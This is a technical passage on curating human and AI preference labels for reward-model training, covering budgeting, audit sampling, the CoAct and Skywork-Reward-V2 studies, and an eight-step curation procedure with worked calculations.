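In content moderation, for example, a quick check might cost $1 and a full investigation $10. A $1,000 budget would then pay for 100 investigations, or for 50 investigations and 500 quick checks. Cheap judgments are worth buying only if they add enough information for their price. Dong and colleagues prove that a team always needs some full labels, because without them the estimate doesn't settle on the right value, however much data the team collects.

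The method selects items at random, each with a known probability, which can be higher for the most informative items. It estimates a statistic, such as how strongly hedging words are related to politeness, and doesn't train a language model.

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, choose items for checking while training a model on reasoning problems. Each round of their method, CoAct, has five steps:

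1. The model answers each problem eight times. The most common final answer becomes the preferred response and the least common one the rejected response.
2. A checker reviews the pairs on which the eight answers agree least.
3. The checker also reviews some pairs with high agreement, choosing problems that look least like those the model is known to have solved correctly. This is meant to find errors that the model makes consistently.
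4. The model writes new problems similar to ones it has solved, and labels them in the same way.
5. Training uses the checked pairs together with the unchecked pairs that had high agreement.

The checker was GPT-5, which had access to the correct answers and reviewed 300 pairs per round. The main experiments therefore show the value of reliable checks, but not how well human checks would work. The table shows Llama3-8B's accuracy after four rounds.

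| Problems | Random checks only | Best rival selection method | CoAct, checked pairs only | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.6% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.1% | 13.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WebInstruct (physics) | 9.6% | 14.9% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

CoAct's full method had the highest accuracy, but its way of choosing pairs was less effective than the best rival method when both used only checked pairs. The improvement therefore came from adding self-labelled pairs and new problems. Across these tests and three more with Qwen3-4B, the full method beat the best rival by 0.3 to 4.8 points, although the paper reports a lead of 4 to 8 points.

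Xu and colleagues also derive a formula for the benefit of adding AI labels to checked ones. With 300 checked labels and 3,000 AI labels of which 20% are wrong, it predicts that the model's shortfall from the best possible one would shrink by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{3000\,(1-2\times 0.2)^2}{300}} \approx 2.1$$

This assumes that the AI's errors are random. Consistent errors on unfamiliar problems, which CoAct tries to find, don't fit that assumption.

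### Why difficult items can't serve as a random audit

CoAct was good at finding consistent errors. Between 83% and 87% of the high-agreement pairs it picked had the wrong answer marked as preferred, far more than in a random selection. The picked pairs are therefore useful for correcting labels, but not for estimating how many labels are wrong. A team that took 85% as the judge's error rate would throw away many good labels. Using such a sample in the debiased loss would make the correction far too strong.

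A team can still check suspicious items more often if it selects at random within each group and then weights the results. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI labels look suspicious. The team checks 200 random labels from the suspicious group and finds 100 errors, then checks 200 from the other 9,000 and finds 10. The raw error rate is 110 out of 400, or 27.5%. The estimate for the whole set is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.50 + 9{,}000 \times 0.05}{10{,}000} = 9.5\%$$

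Checking only the suspicious group would leave the team with no information about the other 9,000 labels, where nearly half of the errors are.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

The largest documented project that combines human and AI labelling is *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million and trained reward models with up to 8 billion parameters on them. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people and AI judges worked in eight rounds:

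1. AI models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs and how to judge it.
2. People verify a core set of labels. They may use search engines and AI assistants but have to make the final decision themselves.
3. The developers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-verified ones.
4. For each mistake, they find up to eight similar pairs that nobody has verified. They also find a few for uncertain correct answers, for example three if the model gave the right choice a probability of 70%.
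5. Several AI judges label these new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

In the second stage, the developers filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. They trained another reward model on the human-verified labels alone. One of their filters kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges.

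The developers tested parts of the process on an early version of the data. After eight rounds, the average benchmark scores were as follows.

| Method | Kept pairs only | Kept pairs plus reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human-guided | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| AI only | 74.2 | 74.5 |

A separate test of the first round also favoured human work. Human filtering raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting reward model, compared with 0.1 for filtering with AI judges alone. Adding human-verified examples to the AI judges' prompts improved AI labelling by 0.9 points.

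Human involvement alone doesn't explain the gain, because the annotators' tools made a large difference.

| What annotators could use | Reward model score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The AI-written description and guideline as well | 72.1 |
| Search engines and AI assistants as well | 74.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation is smaller than the difference of up to 0.6 points the developers found between the data subsets before the test. Most of the benefit came from AI tools that made it easier for people to verify answers.

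The developers also asked people to check the second-stage filter. These reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of the labels it reversed. The 92% is well above the roughly 70% at which reversing labels became better than dropping them in the earlier example. Adding reversed pairs from the discarded data raised the best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

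These results may not extend to questions of taste. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The developers acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences. They also report that AI judges guided by human examples matched the verified labels on 93% of objective pairs, compared with 81% for people without AI tools. That comparison favours the AI judges, because annotators had used AI tools to produce the verified labels.

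The human part of the project was fairly small. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the prices given earlier, these labels would cost between $8,000 and $84,000, well below the upper limit of $350,000.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes an example budget in which human labels cost $0.50 per pair, guided AI labels $0.05 and automatic filtering $0.01. It divides $50,000 among 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels and several million filtered pairs. But the human and guided AI labels alone cost $50,000, leaving nothing for filtering. With 200,000 guided AI labels instead of 500,000, the budget would also cover 1.5 million filtered pairs.

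### Splitting labels by subject

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), people labelled helpfulness and an AI judge labelled harmlessness. Anthropic trained one reward model on both sets of labels. Because people and the AI judged different qualities, they never gave contradictory labels for the same pair.

This division makes sense when one source is clearly better at a subject, or when the work is unpleasant for people. It also hides disagreement between the sources. Suppose a user asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller. The helpfulness labels may train the reward model to favour a direct answer, while the harmlessness labels may train it to favour a refusal. The balance will depend partly on how many labels of each kind there are, even if nobody chose those numbers with that balance in mind. A team needs an overlap set, labelled by both sources, to find such cases.

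A team today might assign each subject to humans or AI models depending on which can check the answers. The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper reports that AI models were more efficient and reliable than its human annotators on mathematics and code, where the annotators often lacked the expertise. It also reports that different AI models had their own strong biases, especially on questions with several correct answers or none.

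### What developers disclose

Lambert describes the balance between human and AI labels in the leading models as unknown, and calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and a full account of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human preference datasets that developers have released for their models.

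Developers have disclosed some details of their process. Meta's report on Llama 2, for example, describes 14 stages of data collection. Contracts are one obstacle to releasing more, since data suppliers' standard terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data.

Even a published ratio of human to AI labels would not fully show how much people contribute. According to Lambert, much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and creating tasks at the limit of what models can do. A developer could use AI for nearly all of its preference labels and still depend on people for the prompts and tasks. In Skywork-Reward-V2, human-verified labels were a tiny share of the data but guided the selection of the rest.

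## A curation procedure worked through with numbers

Developers disclose so little about their data that a new team has to assemble a procedure from separate studies. In the table below, "tested" means an experiment compared results with and without the step, or a similar one. "Inferred" means the step follows from a measurement or calculation, and "common sense" means it is ordinary good practice. None of the studies tested all eight steps together.

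| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Record how each label came about, and keep the raw labels | Common sense |
| 2. Have every source label the same random overlap set under both protocols | Inferred |
| 3. Tabulate agreement by source, protocol and topic, with reversals separate from tie conflicts | Inferred |
| 4. Find the cause of a conflict before choosing a treatment | Inferred |
| 5. Drop, correct, weight or relabel | Tested, with mixed results |
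| 6. Split training and test data by prompt | Tested |
| 7. Train with and without each treatment | Common sense |
| 8. Evaluate under both protocols, with people who did not supply the training labels | Tested for the protocols, inferred for the people |

### Step 1: what to record

Suppose the person in the onion example saw response B first and chose it. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
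|---|---|
| Prompt and responses | Onion question, A and B, and the model that wrote each |
| Source | Annotator 17 |
| Protocol and scale | Ranking, with a tie option |
| Guideline or judge prompt | Version 3 |
| Order shown | B, then A |
| Date and session | 4 March, second session |
| Raw answer | First response |
| Later changes | None |

Without a record of the order, nobody can tell which response the person chose, or check whether this annotator favours whatever comes first. A fixed order can also be misleading. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small evaluator to predict people's choices in HH-RLHF from a language model's internal activity. The evaluator was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred response always came first, but only 19.2% of the time when it came second. Averaging the scores over both orders gave an accuracy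 of 64.7%.

The exact wording of the instructions also matters, and a column that contains only the word "ranking" doesn't record it. Bansal and colleagues' rating prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo asked for step-by-step thinking before the score, while their ranking prompt asked for only the choice, so some of the conflict between the two formats may come from the reasoning. The crowdworkers' tie option read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", which probably reduced the number of ties.

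Recording dates helps a team isolate bad deliveries. According to Lambert, suppliers deliver data in weekly batches, and buyers expect to throw out more of the early ones. The repeat tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose also need dates to show that the two answers came from different sessions. Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since that person may reward flattery. A team can study this only if it records who wrote each prompt.

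Most checks, including reliability estimates like those of Huang and colleagues, need only a pseudonymous annotator ID. Checking whose views a filter removes also requires demographic data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes PRISM as unusual in providing this data.

Curators need to keep the raw labels whenever they merge them. When three crowdworkers gave three different answers, Bansal and colleagues picked the combined label at random. In a file with only combined labels, a label picked this way looks the same as one from a unanimous vote.

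### Step 2: how large an overlap set to build

Every source rates both responses in each overlap pair and, in a separate sitting, ranks them. If $n$ is the number of randomly chosen pairs and $p$ the agreement rate, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 overlap pairs, the margin of error is widest at 50% agreement, where it is 4.9 percentage points. At 80% agreement, it is 3.9 points. The margin barely depends on whether the full dataset has 10,000 pairs or 10 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many overlap pairs.

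An audit of 400 is much less precise for narrower questions. This table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates in the data from Bansal and colleagues.

| What the audit measures | Pairs available | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement between formats (42%) | 400 | 4.8 points |
| Share of reversals (8.9%) | 400 | 2.8 points |
| Agreement when both formats have a winner (62%) | 93 | 10 points |
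| Agreement within one of eight equal topics (42%) | 50 | 14 points |

These margins assume the pairs are independent, so the team should draw one pair per prompt. If it draws ten pairs from each of 40 prompts, and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 pairs are only as informative as about 210 independent ones. The widest margin then grows from 4.9 points to 6.8.

With three people per pair, the overlap set needs 2,400 human ratings and 1,200 human rankings. These 3,600 labels would cost about $600 at the 17 cents per label that Bansal and colleagues paid, or $3,600 to $36,000 at Lambert's $1 to $10. The AI labels would cost about $10 at the 2023 prices.

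### Step 3: tabulating the conflicts

The published GPT-3.5-Turbo table, scaled to 1,000 pairs, can illustrate the next steps.

| Group | Ratings | Ranking | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double ties | Equal | Flipped with the order | 277 |
| Agreed winners | A winner | The same winner | 143 |
| Reversals | A winner | The opposite winner | 89 |
| Tie conflicts | Equal | A winner | 297 |
| Tie conflicts | A winner | Flipped with the order | 194 |

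A team needs one such table for each source and for each topic with enough pairs. It also needs tables that compare sources within one protocol.

### Step 4: finding the cause

Processing errors are the easiest causes to rule out. In an earlier version of Kirin's work, shortening long conversations from the end cut off the final replies, the only part where the two responses differed, and made 7.7% of the test pairs identical. Counting identical pairs after every processing step would catch this. A scale that runs the wrong way or a file with swapped columns reverses preferences, and these errors should be fixed before any weighting method is applied.

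Next, the team can collect a second set of ratings and a second set of rankings for about 100 of the overlap pairs. If an AI judge's two sets of ratings agree on 85% of pairs, and so do its two sets of rankings, but its ratings and rankings agree with each other on only 42%, the format is changing the answers. If the repeats within each format agree on only 45%, most of the conflict between ratings and rankings is random error.

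Reading the conflicting pairs can reveal errors that affect many labels at once. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a prompt that asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response labelled as better began with the correct number, 13, but continued with unrelated problems and solutions. The paper's method estimated a 3.7% chance that the label was right and gave the label little weight. A person who reads the pair can also identify the broken rule and then use a program to find every response that breaks it.

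An independent reward model can help choose which pairs to read. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that such a model often scored the rejected response higher in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. These disagreements may be the reward model's mistakes. Pairs chosen this way have to stay out of the random audit.

### Step 5: deciding what to keep

The strictest option keeps only the 143 agreed winners and discards 86% of the data. Keeping the tie conflicts at a lower weight leaves 634 pairs. The last row of the table shows the more common practice of training on every ranking that has a winner.

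| Choice | Pairs | Tie conflicts among them | Average rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed winners only | 143 | 0% | 1.22 |
| Agreed winners and tie conflicts | 634 | 77% | 0.62 |
| Every ranking with a winner | 529 | 56% | 0.52 |

The gaps come from Bansal and colleagues, who report averages of 1.22 points for pairs with agreed winners and 1.12 for other pairs whose ratings differ. The pairs with agreed winners are therefore not especially easy. Ratings are whole numbers, so an average of 1.22 means that at least 78% of these pairs were one point apart. Still, the strict filter removes every pair with equal ratings, many of which are the kind of close comparison a reward model has to make between similar responses.

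The filter can also unintentionally change the mix of topics. Suppose half of the 1,000 pairs are factual and half are creative, and 100 factual pairs and 43 creative pairs have an agreed winner. Creative writing then falls from 50% of the data to 30%.

How much weight the tie conflicts deserve depends on how often their winners are right. Both formats had a winner for 232 pairs and agreed on 143, or 62%. If each format is right with probability $a$ and they make their errors independently, then

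$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.62$$

which gives an $a$ of about 0.74. Agreed winners would then be right 89% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because one judge supplied both labels and its biases can affect both.

For the tie conflicts, the overlap set shows how often the one recorded winner matches the human choice. A label that is right half the time carries no information, so a reasonable weight relative to an agreed winner is

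$$w = \frac{2p_{\text{tie}} - 1}{2p_{\text{agreed}} - 1}$$

where each $p$ is the share of labels in that group that are right. The next table estimates how many error-free labels would be as informative as each choice.

| Tie conflicts with the right winner | Weight $w$ | Agreed winners only | All 634, equal weights | All 634, tie conflicts weighted by $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.13 | 87 | 41 | 92 |
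| 65% | 0.38 | 87 | 106 | 131 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 87 | 201 | 210 |

Keeping the tie conflicts at full weight is better than dropping them only if more than about 63% of their winners are right. With the correct weight, keeping them never does harm in this calculation but may add almost nothing. The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, so a training run still has to confirm the choice. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* leaves ties for future work, so it doesn't settle the question either.

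The two kinds of tie conflict may need different weights. In 297 pairs, the judge chose the same response in both orders. In the other 194, its choice flipped, so the only evidence for a winner is a rating gap, usually of one point. If the judge's probabilities are available, they can still show a preference in some of the flipped pairs. For example, if the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when A comes second, its choice has flipped, but the average of 67.5% favours A.

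The 89 reversals are few enough for people to label again. Three votes on each would take 267 judgments and cost about $45 at 17 cents per judgment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests giving those people search engines and AI tools if the answers can be checked. Editing the ratings with POISE, Wang and colleagues' method, makes sense only if the overlap set shows that the rankings are more accurate than the ratings. Reliability weights like those in RGPO need many labels per annotator. The 277 double ties are worth keeping only if the loss accepts ties and people agree that the responses are equally good.

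### Step 6: splitting by prompt

Bansal and colleagues collected five responses per prompt, which make ten pairs. If a team randomly assigns 80% of the pairs to training, nearly every test pair will contain a response the model has already seen in training. Each test pair shares a response with six other pairs, and the chance that all six are also in the test set is $0.2^6$, or about 1 in 16,000.

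In Kirin's earlier work, a simple classifier appeared to be 84.5% accurate when its test examples came from the same pairs as its training examples. Its accuracy was about 61% in the corrected evaluation, which kept both examples from a pair together in either the training set or the test set.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by splitting on the prompt or other shared context, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. To keep the split stable as new labels arrive, a team can calculate a fixed number from each prompt's text and use it to assign the prompt to a set. Reworded copies of a prompt need to go in the same set.

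The same check applies to public benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found 5,402 prompts in its own training data that overlapped with RewardBench, and similar overlaps in other widely used datasets. Scores went up after its developers removed the affected pairs and retrained. The overlap hadn't visibly helped the model, but they needed a clean version to find that out.

### Step 7: testing each treatment

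A treatment that removes data changes both the quality and the amount of data, so it needs a control of the same size. If the team in the example had 100,000 pairs, it could train these five reward models:

| Run | Training pairs |
|---|---|
| 1. Every ranking with a winner | 52,900 |
| 2. Agreed winners only | 14,300 |
| 3. Random sample of run 1 | 14,300 |
| 4. Agreed winners and tie conflicts, equal weights | 63,400 |
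| 5. The same pairs, with tie conflicts at a lower weight | 63,400 |

Comparing runs 2 and 3 shows whether agreement picks out better labels. Comparing runs 2 and 1 shows whether the improvement makes up for the lost data, and comparing runs 5 and 4 isolates the effect of the weights. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a similar design, with randomly chosen, unchecked pairs as one of the baselines. It made this comparison only in the first of its eight rounds, since each later round depended on the one before.

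Each run needs several random seeds. A score of 93% on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so a half-point gain from a single run is no reason to adopt a treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering annotators by consistency improves reward models, so that filter needs its own run.

### Step 8: evaluating the result

The evaluation should include both ratings and rankings, because each format favours the model trained on it. Bansal and colleagues report that on 188 instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model trained on rankings led the one trained on ratings by 5.9 points when the evaluator ranked answers and trailed it by 3.5 when the evaluator rated them. If the two evaluations disagree, curators can choose between them based on the intended use. Rankings are closer to choosing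 the best of several answers, and ratings are closer to deciding whether one answer is good enough to show a user.

The evaluators should be people whose labels are not in the training data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that language-understanding models did not generalise to examples from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training data. Those annotators had written the examples themselves, so the effect on preference labels may be smaller. Reserving 5 of 20 annotators for evaluation is an easy precaution.

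An AI evaluator should also be unrelated to the judge that supplied training labels and to the models that wrote the responses. Rewording the evaluation prompt is no substitute, since *Preference Leakage* found that favouritism between related models persisted for the main model pairs after rewording.

One benchmark isn't enough either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that as reward models improved from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, their scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently rise.

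### Matching symptoms to treatments

The last table gives a first treatment for six common patterns. The causes are the likeliest ones, so the check comes before the treatment.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | First treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals concentrated in one source | Reversed scale, misread guidelines or a weak judge | Read 50 reversals and the source's instructions | Fix the error and relabel; leave the source out until it passes a new audit |
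| Many ties in ratings | Coarse scale, or a judge that uses only a few scores | Plot the scores | Use rankings that stay the same in both orders; keep the ratings as a measure of absolute quality |
| One source favours length | Systematic bias | Compare how often each source picks the longer response in the same pairs | Correct the source's labels with a random human sample |
| People split evenly | Different tastes, an unclear request or no real preference | Ask the same people again | Train on the vote share if answers are stable; drop the pair if they aren't |
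| Choices flip with the order | Position bias on close pairs | Show every pair in both orders | Average the judge's probabilities over both orders |
| Conflicts rise after a certain date | New guidelines, annotators or judge version | Compare the records from before and after | Treat the two periods as separate sources |
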